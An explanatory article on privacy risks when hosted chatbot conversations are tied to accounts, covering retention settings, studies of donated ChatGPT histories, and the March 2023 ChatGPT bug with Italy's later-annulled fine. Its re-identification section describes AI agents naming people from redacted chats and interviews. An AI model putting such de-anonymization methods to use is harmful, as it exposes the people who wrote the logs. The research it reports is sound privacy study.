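# Data exposure risks when chat histories are linked to accounts on hosted AI services

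## How hosted chatbots store conversations and tie them to a person

A hosted chatbot is a conversational AI service that runs on a company's computers instead of on the user's device. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. Whatever a user types goes to the company, which keeps it by default. A conversation log is the stored record of a user's prompts and the model's replies, along with their times and settings. An account identifier is anything that ties a log to one user, such as an email address, an internal user number, a phone number or a payment record.

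A very large number of people have such logs. CTV News reported that OpenAI passed one billion active users less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Google reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

### The path of one message

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots because the prompt combines a health matter with an implied request for a location.

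The message starts in a browser or a phone app. Opening the page already gives the provider the device's IP address (the number of its internet connection), the browser type and the time of the visit. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists all of these as data the company collects, along with device identifiers and a general location worked out from the IP address. The page may also contain a third-party tracker, code from another company that reports what visitors do there.

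Without a login, a provider recognises a returning visitor mainly by a cookie, a small file that the site leaves in the browser. This stops working when the user clears the cookie or switches devices. After sign-in, the cookie points to an account, which stays the same across devices. At OpenAI, the account record can include a name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. Jazlan and colleagues describe this as a shift from browser-level identifiers to ones "directly linked to a person". They also note that so many people accept it because many chatbots allow some use without an account but reserve chat history and file uploads for those who sign in.

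Signing out weakens the link between a chat and a person but doesn't make the user anonymous. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) promises not to associate signed-out chats with a Google account, but the company still processes the user's IP address and browser type.

Next the message reaches the provider's application server, which is ordinary software separate from the AI model. The server checks the account, files the message under a conversation number and assembles the model's input. The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so each time the server has to combine the new message with the provider's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the chat, and whatever the service holds as memory.

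Memory means facts about a user that the service takes from past chats, stores and adds to later ones. The user asks the service to save some of these facts, and the provider's software infers others. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists custom instructions, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. When a user types "pregnancy test near me", the model may therefore also receive their home town and something they wrote about a partner months before.

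Choosing not to save a chat rarely means that nothing is stored, because the earlier turns have to be kept somewhere for the conversation to continue. When a Gemini user turns saving off, Google still uses the last 24 hours of the chat to answer and keeps the text with the account for a short period.

The server now passes the assembled text to the model. Large services usually run the model on machines they own or rent. A wrapper app sends users' prompts to another company's model and keeps its own copy of the conversations. A router forwards prompts to one of several inference providers, companies that run a model on their own machines and answer requests from others. With either a wrapper app or a router, a second company handles the text under its own terms.

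Chat data can also leave the service. When ChatGPT searches the web, OpenAI may use remembered details such as location or diet to refine the query, so a fact from an old chat can end up in a search. Some customised versions of ChatGPT send data to outside services, whose privacy policies then govern how long they keep it.

The reply comes back through the application server, which adds it to the log. Chatbots typically also give the conversation a title, often drawn from the prompt, and its own web address.

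### The copies left behind

The chat in the sidebar is the copy that users know about. Providers keep others for their own purposes, and these follow different rules.

Safety monitoring produces one such set. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes "application state", the data a feature needs in order to work, from "abuse monitoring logs", which may contain prompts, replies and the results of automated classifiers. A setting that stops the storage of application state does not necessarily stop the logging. Consumer services also keep safety records, and can keep a classifier's results longer than the chat itself. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for a flagged chat and seven years for its safety scores.

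*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a newer kind of record called "safety summaries". These are short notes, not transcripts, that a model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or intent to harm others. ChatGPT can draw on them in a later, separate conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and restricts them to rare, serious cases. They still cover some of the most sensitive things a person can type, and they are not always accurate. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. Turning memory off does not disable this safety use.

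Analytics software records clicks, errors and page views, and customer-support widgets keep their own records. Jazlan and colleagues found that on several sites these records included the user's email address or name. Subcontractors also hold copies. OpenAI stores content on its service providers' systems as well as its own, and sends selected portions out for safety work and for annotation, in which people label text to help train or test models. Backups can keep data after the original is deleted. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, files that business customers delete can remain for up to 30 more days.

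| Copy | Does it carry an account identifier? | What happens when the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Yes | Leaves the user's view at once and storage later |
| Saved memory | Yes | Can stay until the user deletes it separately |
| Separately saved files | Yes | Stay until the user deletes them separately |
| Safety-monitoring records | Usually, since providers enforce their rules against accounts | Can stay if the provider has flagged the chat |
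| Analytics and support records | On some sites, an email address, name or user number | Can stay; Google keeps data on how often someone uses Gemini until the account itself goes |
| Copies for outside reviewers | Not at Google, which disconnects them from the account first | Stay until their own period ends |
| Training copies | Not at Anthropic, which de-identifies them | Stay in training runs already under way and in finished models |
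| Backups | Generally the same as the original | Expire later than the original |

### What the settings do

The retention period is how long a provider keeps a log, including any time after the user deletes it. This period may have no fixed end. For example, OpenAI keeps regular ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, unless they are removed sooner under an employer's or school's policy.

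Users often confuse hiding a chat, deleting it and excluding it from training. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation removes it from the main list, but OpenAI keeps it for as long as it would have otherwise. The option "Don't mention this again" on ChatGPT's memory page can be similarly misleading, because it makes the chatbot bring up a fact less often without deleting the source.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the screen immediately, and the provider clears it from storage over the following days or weeks. OpenAI makes exceptions for security, for legal obligations, and for chats it has already separated from the account. Deleting one item also does not delete related ones. For example, Google warns that deleting a Gemini chat does not delete a public link previously created to share it.

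People can use a training opt-out to tell the provider not to train models on their chats, but this setting does not by itself stop storage. When a ChatGPT user switches off "Improve the model for everyone", all their old conversations stay in the sidebar, where anyone who gets into the account can read them. Google uses one switch, Keep Activity, to control both saved history and training. Turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Drive and several other services.

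A temporary chat stays out of the user's history and memory, and the provider deletes it after a set time. Some providers call it private or incognito chat, though it is not always as isolated as those names suggest. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat can still read existing memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message, and that OpenAI may keep a copy for safety purposes. Saving the chat turns it into a regular one, which OpenAI may then use for memory and training if the account's settings allow it.

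De-identification means removing names and other direct identifiers from a log while keeping the rest of the text. The remaining text can still identify the user. If they pasted in a CV or signed a draft letter, unlinking the chat from their account does not remove their name from the text. Google disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them, but still asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Disconnecting chats also has a drawback for users, because Google does not delete reviewed chats when they clear their activity. Its stated reason is that those chats are no longer connected to the account.

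Zero data retention is a provider's promise, made mostly to business and developer customers, not to store prompts after producing the reply. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this promise for approved customers who build on its models. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and some features, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, still save data.

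Safety monitoring has made it harder for providers to promise zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' storage for the company's most capable models because some misuse shows up only across many requests, though it offers eligible businesses a temporary exemption. OpenAI is trying to detect such misuse with automated checks on data that stays under the customer's control or is encrypted with the customer's keys. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans.

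People may not find the privacy settings they have. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students draft emails and search long documents on an imitation of ChatGPT, without telling them that the study concerned privacy. Although the students had more technical training than most users, in the first session they concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for the personal details in the material. In the second, a panel flagged names, addresses and similar items before each message was sent, and offered shortcuts to the training opt-out and the memory switch. Awareness and use of the opt-out rose, although the same control had been in the settings menu throughout. The sample was small, and the panel always came second, so practice may explain part of the change.

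### What the link to a person adds

Someone reading a chat log that isn't linked to an account might learn that somebody once asked where to find a pregnancy test nearby. If the log is linked to an account, the reader also learns who asked, on what date and from roughly where, and can read the questions that came before and after. The earlier ones might concern a missed period or a relationship, and the later ones a clinic or an employer's leave policy. Each question may be harmless alone, but in order and under one name they form a medical and personal history that the user never intended to write.

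Linking chats to an identifier also lets someone search for them by person. A jealous partner or an opposing lawyer can start with a name and ask for everything stored under it, rather than having to find the text first and then guess who wrote it. An email address can also connect the chats to other records, because shops, clinics and employers have the same address on their lists, and anyone who holds two such lists can join them.

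The link does have a use for the user, who can review, export or delete only what the provider can find under their account.

### Who might obtain a log

The provider has the log, and its staff can read some of it. OpenAI limits access to authorised people who are investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, or improving models where the user has not opted out. Contractors may see content for the same reasons. The logs can also pass to another company if it buys the provider. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to transfer personal data in a merger or bankruptcy.

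When an employer provides ChatGPT through a business account, its administrators can open the content of members' accounts. On eligible enterprise plans, even temporary chats remain available to the organisation's compliance tools for 30 days. A worker who opens a personal account with a work email address exposes less, but OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists.

Advertisers mostly receive information about conversations rather than the conversations themselves. OpenAI personalises the ads it shows to Free and Go users and shares limited data with marketing partners, but says it does not give advertisers users' conversations. Google says it does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads. These are promises by two companies, and practice across the market is looser. Jazlan and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 chatbots they tested sent some information to at least one outside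 company.

Courts and police can demand logs by legal order, and these orders can also require a provider to keep data past its normal deletion date. Even without a legal order, OpenAI's policy allows it to share data with authorities to prevent fraud, to protect someone's safety, or when the company decides that a user has broken its terms.

Outsiders can read conversations without the provider's permission. A stranger may find a conversation through a public link or a poorly secured database. A thief with the user's password can sign in and read the entire saved history.

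## What real ChatGPT histories reveal about their owners

How much a stranger could learn from someone's chat history depends on what that person typed. In 2026 several research groups measured this using complete ChatGPT histories that users had downloaded and donated. These histories are closer to what a provider stores than chats gathered from public links are, because nobody selected individual conversations for publication.

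The largest set of chat histories came from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In February 2026, researchers at Rutgers University recruited people through Clickworker, a site for small paid jobs, and asked them to export their whole ChatGPT history and answer a short survey. Software replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders as the files came in. The researchers excluded people with ten messages or fewer, which left 1,057 users. The median user had 75 conversations and 427 prompts. Two of the studies below use this same group, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

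The donors were not typical of their countries. About 77% were under 35, two-thirds were men, and all of them were able to export their chat history and willing to share it for money. People with something to hide probably didn't take part or deleted chats first, which would make the donated histories less revealing than average. But the researchers had also removed the lightest users, whose histories reveal the least.

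### What people type about themselves

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable Meta model, to flag messages in which users revealed something about themselves. It flagged 428,865 of the 1,242,109 user messages in the unfiltered collection, or 34.5%.

Most of the flagged material is ordinary. A quarter of the messages concerned work or education, 19% concerned habits and 12% mood or personality. People rarely stated their age (1.5%) or gender (0.3%). Two of the smaller categories are more worrying. The model classified about 8,000 messages under account credentials and about 8,600 under personal identifiers.

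The median user's first flagged message came 14% of the way through their history, or around the 60th prompt for someone with 427. Later disclosures came at a nearly steady rate, and on average 52% of a person's flagged messages fell in the first half of their history. Deleting the older half of a chat history would therefore remove about half of the disclosures.

The 34.5% figure is rough. The flagging instructions covered only statements about things like age, gender, family role and religion, but most of the flagged messages were about work, habits and other matters, so the model evidently went well beyond its instructions. A second prompt, used to sort the flagged messages into categories, included an instruction to assume that whatever users ask about concerns themselves. Under this rule, a remark about blocking trackers in Firefox counted as a disclosure of habits. One author checked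 the flagging by hand on 100 messages, which is weak support for a count of this size.

### What a model can infer once those messages are gone

Providers and researchers often treat de-identified chat logs as safe to share. Outside reviewers and academics receive such logs, and OpenAI has had to produce 20 million of them in litigation. To test this assumption, Zaman and Garimella deleted every flagged message and asked the same Llama model to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. They ran the test twenty times for each user and trait, starting with the first 5% of the history and adding 5% each time.

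They report most results as F1 scores. For a single group, such as women, the score combines precision (the share of the model's "female" guesses that are right) with recall (the share of the women that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted version averages the groups' scores in proportion to group size, and a perfect score is 1. The table also shows accuracy, which is easier to interpret, and the result of always guessing the most common answer.

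| Trait | Correct from first 5% of history | Correct from full history | Correct if always guessing the commonest answer | Weighted F1, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 59% | 81% | 43% (India) | 0.86 |
| Gender | 73% | 76% | 66% (male) | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 43% | 52% | 40% (25–34) | 0.51 |

Country is clearly the strongest result, although some of that accuracy comes from obvious clues such as language, since Brazilians tend to write in Portuguese. The gender result is weaker than its score of 0.76 suggests, because the model beat a constant guess of "male" by only ten percentage points. Most of the signal for gender is present in the first 5% of a history. Zaman and Garimella say the same of country, but accuracy for country rose by another 22 points as the model received more of the history.

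The model gave a short reason for each guess, and the researchers read 600 of these. It gave programming, Linux and finance as reasons for guessing "male", technical skill for a Western country, fluent English for the United States, and an interest in current software for youth. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed 113 users in the United States or Britain, where none of them lived, and got the age bracket wrong for all 59 users aged 45 or over. These errors fit the reasons it gave, although a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it reached an answer.

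De-identification therefore fails some people more than others. A young male programmer in India is easy to profile because he matches the model's usual guesses. The model might guess that a woman doing the same job in Lahore is an American man. Her real traits would stay hidden, but any advertiser who relied on the guess would treat her as someone else.

Zaman and Garimella used the same model, Llama 3.3, to delete the revealing messages and to make the guesses. They see this as a strength, because the guesses couldn't draw on knowledge the filter lacked. But the filter processed one message at a time, while the guesses were based on all the remaining messages together. Clues too weak to flag in a single message could still be revealing in combination, and any redaction tool that works message by message has the same weakness. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, so current models would probably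 infer more.

### Chats compared with searches and videos

Google and YouTube have held revealing histories for much longer than chatbots have. To compare them, Zaman and Garimella asked 212 of the Indian donors for their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing records as well, and ran the same kind of test on each. These are the weighted F1 scores:

| Trait | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube viewing |
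|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Vote in the 2024 election | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT histories revealed the most about age, education and voting. Search histories revealed more about income and about religion, where people had looked up specific prayers and rituals. Overall, a chat history is about as revealing as a search history, and someone with both would learn more than from either alone.

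The small differences in the table mean little. Men made up 174 of the 212 donors, so always guessing "male" would have been right 82% of the time. The model identified about 23 of the 38 women from their Google searches and about 20 from their chats, a difference of about three people.

These six traits also don't capture the most distinctive feature of a chat, which is that the chatbot can draw out more details by asking questions. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search for "knee pain" reveals little by itself. But a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user then supplies the place, date and activity.

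### Health questions

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked for health information in 179,057 conversations from the same 1,057 donors. They used Llama 3.3 to categorize each conversation and rate its privacy risk from 1 to 5. They report that 21.31% of the conversations contained personal health data, though the percentages in their table of risk scores add up to 21.13%. The model rated 3.62% of the conversations as high or extreme risk.

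Health data is a broad category here. About 40% of the health conversations qualified because the user gave an age, gender or occupation as background to a health or fitness question, and another quarter concerned diet, exercise, sleep or supplements. Symptoms accounted for 16%, and stigmatised topics such as HIV, addiction and mental illness for 8%. Two-thirds of the health conversations received a risk score of just 2.

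Zaman and Garimella's categories give a much lower count for the same donors. By their figures, about 22,700 messages concerned physical or mental health. Even if each came from a different conversation, these messages would cover at most 60% of the conversations Zaman and Hoque counted.

A conversation scored 4 if it named a hospital, clinic or doctor, and 5 if it contained a medical record number or a stigmatised condition. About 6,500 conversations (3.62%) scored 4 or 5, an average of six per donor. The rate was higher in Brazil (5.5%) than in the other three countries (3.2% to 3.4%), and higher among women (4.1%) than men (3.4%).

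The classifier was biased towards finding risk here too. It was instructed to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise, so it could count a nursing student revising for an exam as a patient. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 cases and judged the classifier right in 94% of them, but they checked its answers and reasoning instead of labelling the conversations from scratch, which makes agreement more likely.

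The classifier flagged direct clinical identifiers, such as patient numbers, in 632 conversations, although automatic redaction had already run on every file. Either the redaction missed them or the classifier was wrong, so a person would have to check the logs before anyone could call them de-identified.

### What ChatGPT saved to memory

At the time of the study, a ChatGPT export included each memory the service had saved, which researchers could trace to the user message just before it. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 memories from 766 of the donors. They searched the preceding messages for requests such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. Only 4.64% contained one, so the service had apparently saved the rest without an explicit request.

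A separate group of donors gave nearly the same result. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, and found that ChatGPT had started 96% of them. The data came from a collection of 138,000 conversations from 300 users, described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). Those users had obtained their histories through the right of access in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The researchers left out each person's profile file but acknowledged that the conversations alone could identify someone.

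OpenAI disclosed on its help page that ChatGPT might store useful details without being asked, and the app sometimes showed a notice when it did. But OpenAI also said there that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked it to. Dash and colleagues found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of their donors.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. The process they describe works like this:

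1. A user mentions a cough and a slight fever while asking what to do about them.
2. The service condenses the message into a statement about the person. One example in the paper, with its details altered for privacy, begins "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever".
3. The statement leaves out the question and the date, so nothing in it indicates that the illness may have lasted a week.
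4. The service supplies the statement to later conversations as a current fact.

The cough has become an ongoing condition, not a diagnosis, but other entries did record diagnoses. Some combined the illness with the person's age, job and location in a single sentence, though these details might have been months apart in the original chats.

The examples show that this can happen, but Zaman and Hoque did not count how often it did. Their totals don't support the claim that memory keeps the most sensitive material. High or extreme risk was about as common in memory entries (3.63%) as in conversations (3.62%), and symptoms were less common in memory entries (1.8%) than in conversations (3.4%). Zaman and Hoque also found health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, but these were mostly ages, occupations and similar background, and the model gave more than half of those entries its lowest risk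 score.

Dash and colleagues also found that memory in their sample favoured lasting goals and preferences over passing feelings, as OpenAI intended. A model compared the memory entries with users' past messages and classified 77% as direct statements or fair paraphrases, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as having weak or no support. In one case, a request for bands like Nirvana was stored as "User likes Nirvana." A similar error would matter much more if a question about a disease were stored as a claim that the user has it.

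These audits would be hard to repeat on ChatGPT today. By September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the list of separate memories with a summary as the default, and Zaman and Hoque found that exports no longer seemed to contain the individual memories. People can switch back to the older system, but those who keep the default see less detail about what the service has stored about them.

### How much one mental-health conversation gives away

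The donated histories show what people reveal over months. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a person's profile someone could recover from a single conversation. The researchers simulated 240 conversations so that they could check the results against a known profile without exposing a patient. Claude played the user, using a real respondent's answers to a US health survey, and one of OpenAI's GPT models played the chatbot without seeing those answers.

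The GPT model then read each transcript and made up to three guesses at each of 21 attributes, including age, occupation, marital status, depression and past counselling. Its first guesses were correct for 33% of the average profile, or about seven attributes. That rose to 41%, or between eight and nine, when a correct answer among any of the three guesses counted. For the most exposed person, it got 15 of the 21 right.

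The 33% figure is a better guide than the 41% figure, which is inflated because it allows three guesses. The level of psychological distress has only three possible values, so three guesses are bound to include the right one. The same is true of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is currently in counselling.

To see whether the simulation was realistic, Wang and colleagues compared it with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Almost the same number of attributes came up, 9.0 per simulated conversation and 9.1 per real one, but the mix was quite different. The severity of a person's depression emerged in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex emerged in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much clinical detail one chat exposes and understates the incidental biographical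 detail that helps identify the speaker.

Simulated users revealed only slightly more in long conversations than in short ones, and the most distressed revealed no more than the least distressed. If real users behave the same way, keeping a conversation short offers little protection.

### From a trait to a name

Inferring that a user is a young man in India does not identify him, since tens of millions of people fit that description. Identifying someone requires a combination of rarer traits.

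Take an invented case. Somebody holds an unnamed log and knows that its writer lives in a city of one million. The log makes clear that the writer is a nurse, works only at night and takes prescribed sleeping pills. In this city 1% of people are nurses, 2% work only at night and 1.5% take such pills. If the traits are independent, meaning that having one makes a person neither more nor less likely to have the others, the number of people with all three is:

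1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.015 = 3

Of 10,000 nurses, 200 work only at night, and three of those take the pills. Together, these facts from the log narrow the writer down to one of three people, though no single fact came close to identifying the writer.

These traits are not independent, because hospitals need night staff and night work disturbs sleep. If 20% of the nurses work only at night and 10% of those night nurses take sleeping pills, the group shrinks from 10,000 to 2,000 to 200, far more than three. Each step should multiply by the trait's share among the people still in the group, not its share in the whole city.

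Traits that seldom occur together have the opposite effect. If the writer mentioned owning a fishing boat, and only one in 2,000 night nurses owned one, the writer would be the only candidate. With the original three percentages, the true number could be anything from one person to 10,000, the size of the smallest group. Multiplying citywide percentages without checking how the traits overlap can therefore give an estimate that is far too high or far too low.

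The calculation also assumes that every trait is correct. Zaman and Garimella's model was right about country for 81% of users, gender for 76% and age bracket for 52%. If those errors were unrelated, the model would get all three right for only about a third of users. For everyone else, the search would use at least one wrong trait and might identify the wrong person.

Even after narrowing the owner to three candidates, whoever holds the log still needs an outside source, such as a staff directory or a public profile, to identify the three and choose among them. None of this is necessary if the log is linked to an account identifier.

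Ko and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from 30 real ChatGPT conversations that contained personal matters, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. The agent correctly named one person. It used the person's location, employer, research topic and publications to narrow the candidates, then the dates of events in the chats to pick the right one. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the candidates to a broad group. The chats came from at most 12 people connected with the researchers' own group, so the test shows that re-identification is possible but can't be used to estimate how often it would succeed.

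Larger tests have used interviews, which are similar to chats in form. Anthropic has published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about how they use AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, in some cases to a single person. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested the full set and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists are unusually exposed because they describe projects that they also publish under their own names.

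Wen and Li got much higher rates with 822 synthetic interviews, and their best models identified almost half of them. But they based the interviews on people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) similarly takes profiles whose owners are already known and removes the identifying details. Researchers need to know who the owners are to check the answers, so the success rates apply best to users with a public presence. Someone who has published little about themselves is harder to find by web search, though a colleague or relative reading the same log might recognise them from a few lines.

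## The ChatGPT bug of March 2023 and other ways into an account's history

An account identifies its owner, so a stranger who gets into one knows whose chat history they are reading. Providers use logins to prevent such access, showing each person who signs in only their own chats. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats, even though everyone had signed in correctly. OpenAI took the service offline that day. Its *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, published later that week, explains what went wrong.

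### How one user's data reached another

ChatGPT's servers use account information constantly, and querying the main database every time would be slow. OpenAI therefore keeps copies in a cache, a fast temporary store that runs on the open-source software Redis. The servers reach the cache through a pool of shared connections. Each request takes a connection from the pool, receives its reply and returns the connection, which a different user's request may use next.

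The software matched replies to requests by their order. It assumed that the first reply waiting on a connection belonged to whoever had just used it. Take two invented users, Anna and Ben:

1. Anna opens ChatGPT, and the server asks the cache for her chat titles.
2. She closes the page at once. The server cancels the request after sending it but before collecting the reply.
3. The connection returns to the pool with Anna's titles still waiting on it.
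4. Ben opens ChatGPT. The server borrows the same connection, asks for his titles and picks up the first reply in line, which is Anna's.

The leftover reply was usually the wrong type of data for the new request, so the server produced an error and the user had to try again. But if Ben had also requested a list of titles, Anna's list looked valid and appeared in his sidebar.

The flaw was in redis-py, the library that OpenAI's servers used to connect to Redis. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its servers that unintentionally caused a surge in cancelled requests. This gave each connection a small chance of returning the wrong data. The Redis maintainers released a patch, and OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This check matters more for the future because it should catch similar mix-ups whatever their cause.

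### What became visible

Some users saw titles from another active user's chat history. If both were using ChatGPT at about the same time, the first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in the wrong account. OpenAI did not report any case in which a stranger could open a full conversation, but a title drawn from the prompt can still be revealing.

The same bug exposed payment details in two ways, though never full card numbers. Some subscription confirmation emails went to the wrong people and showed the type and last four digits of another customer's card. A subscriber who opened the "Manage my subscription" page might also have seen someone else's name, email address, payment address, card type, last four card digits and expiry date.

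OpenAI said that payment details may have been visible for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. that day. This is an upper estimate of actual exposure, because someone else had to open the misdirected email or the subscription page to see the details. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose details anyone saw was "extremely low", but it didn't publish that number, the number of subscribers behind the percentage, or any figure for chat titles. It also said that a few cases might have occurred before 20 March, though it had confirmed none.

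According to OpenAI's description, the chat titles and the payment details appeared in different places. A stranger might have read the title "Pregnancy test near me" without learning who had asked, or learned a subscriber's name and address without seeing their chats. A first message could have linked a chat to a person if the user had written their name in it.

OpenAI emailed the people whose payment details might have been exposed. People who had only their chat titles shown in another account could not tell from their own screen that this had happened.

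### Italy's block and the €15 million fine

Press reports of the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, to open an investigation. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. The investigation went beyond the bug. In its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority objected mainly that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it, and had no way of checking users' ages.

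According to the decision, OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English at the time, and people signing up did not see a link to it before entering their data. The policy described improving the company's services in general terms. In the Garante's view, this did not adequately inform users that their own chats might be used to train the model.

On 11 April the authority agreed to lift the block if OpenAI met nine conditions. One was that if OpenAI relied on its "legitimate interest" instead of consent to train on users' chats, it had to give users an easily accessible way to object. OpenAI chose legitimate interest and offered an opt-out form. On 28 April it reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. None of the nine conditions concerned how long OpenAI kept chats or how its servers separated one user's data from another's.

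The authority dated its final decision 2 November 2024 and announced it in December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide revenue for 2023, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The money divides as follows:

| Violation the authority found | Fine |
|---|---|
| Legal basis for training, information given to people, and age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign ordered in April 2023 | €5,680,000 |
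| Failure to report the March 2023 bug to the Italian authority | €320,000 |

The bug therefore accounts for about 2% of the fine, and that part was for failing to report it to the Garante. Under the GDPR, a company must report a data breach to the competent authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI reported this one to Ireland's authority on 23 March. It was about to set up an Irish subsidiary, and said it had assumed in good faith that Ireland would pass the information on. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union on that date, so it should have notified Italy directly.

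The two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI's emails to customers meant. The GDPR requires a company to inform the people affected only when the risk to them is high, and the authority treated the emails as a sign that OpenAI had judged the risk high. OpenAI said it had sent them voluntarily. The authority's argument is weak, and it could discourage companies from telling users about smaller breaches.

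When it set the fine, the authority classed the breach as minor, partly because it potentially affected only 440 people in Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users at the time. But the figure of 440 came from OpenAI, which had described the breach to the authority as involving Plus subscribers' names, email addresses and billing details. So it probably doesn't include free users whose chat titles appeared in someone else's sidebar.

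### Where the fine stands now

OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did that May. The Garante later removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

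On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). When a company has its main or only European establishment in one country, the GDPR generally makes that country's authority the lead for cross-border cases, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority had lawfully opened its formal proceeding three weeks earlier but hadn't yet reached a final decision. In the court's view, the Italian authority should have handed the case to Ireland.

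The Garante had argued that the transfer rule covered only ongoing violations, and it had sent those parts of the case to Dublin. It kept the ones it considered finished, including the failure to report the bug. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma found no legal basis for this division. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings the national authorities together, described the opinion's subject as "mainly" continuing violations. The judge reasoned that "mainly" doesn't mean "only", and added that under the Garante's reading a court would have to decide what kind of violation had taken place before deciding who could investigate it.

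The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and didn't examine the others, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI should have reported the bug to Italy.

Lawyers disagree about whether any regulator can still decide the open questions. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish authority will take them over. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt this in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They argue that the Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's establishment in Ireland and may not cover conduct that ended before that establishment existed. If they are right, the ruling removed Italy's authority without giving it to another regulator.

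Their objection is strongest for the bug, because the 72-hour reporting deadline passed before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. An Irish case on this charge would also be strange, because the Irish authority is the only one OpenAI notified.

No fine is now in force. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. The case history in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

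### Stolen logins

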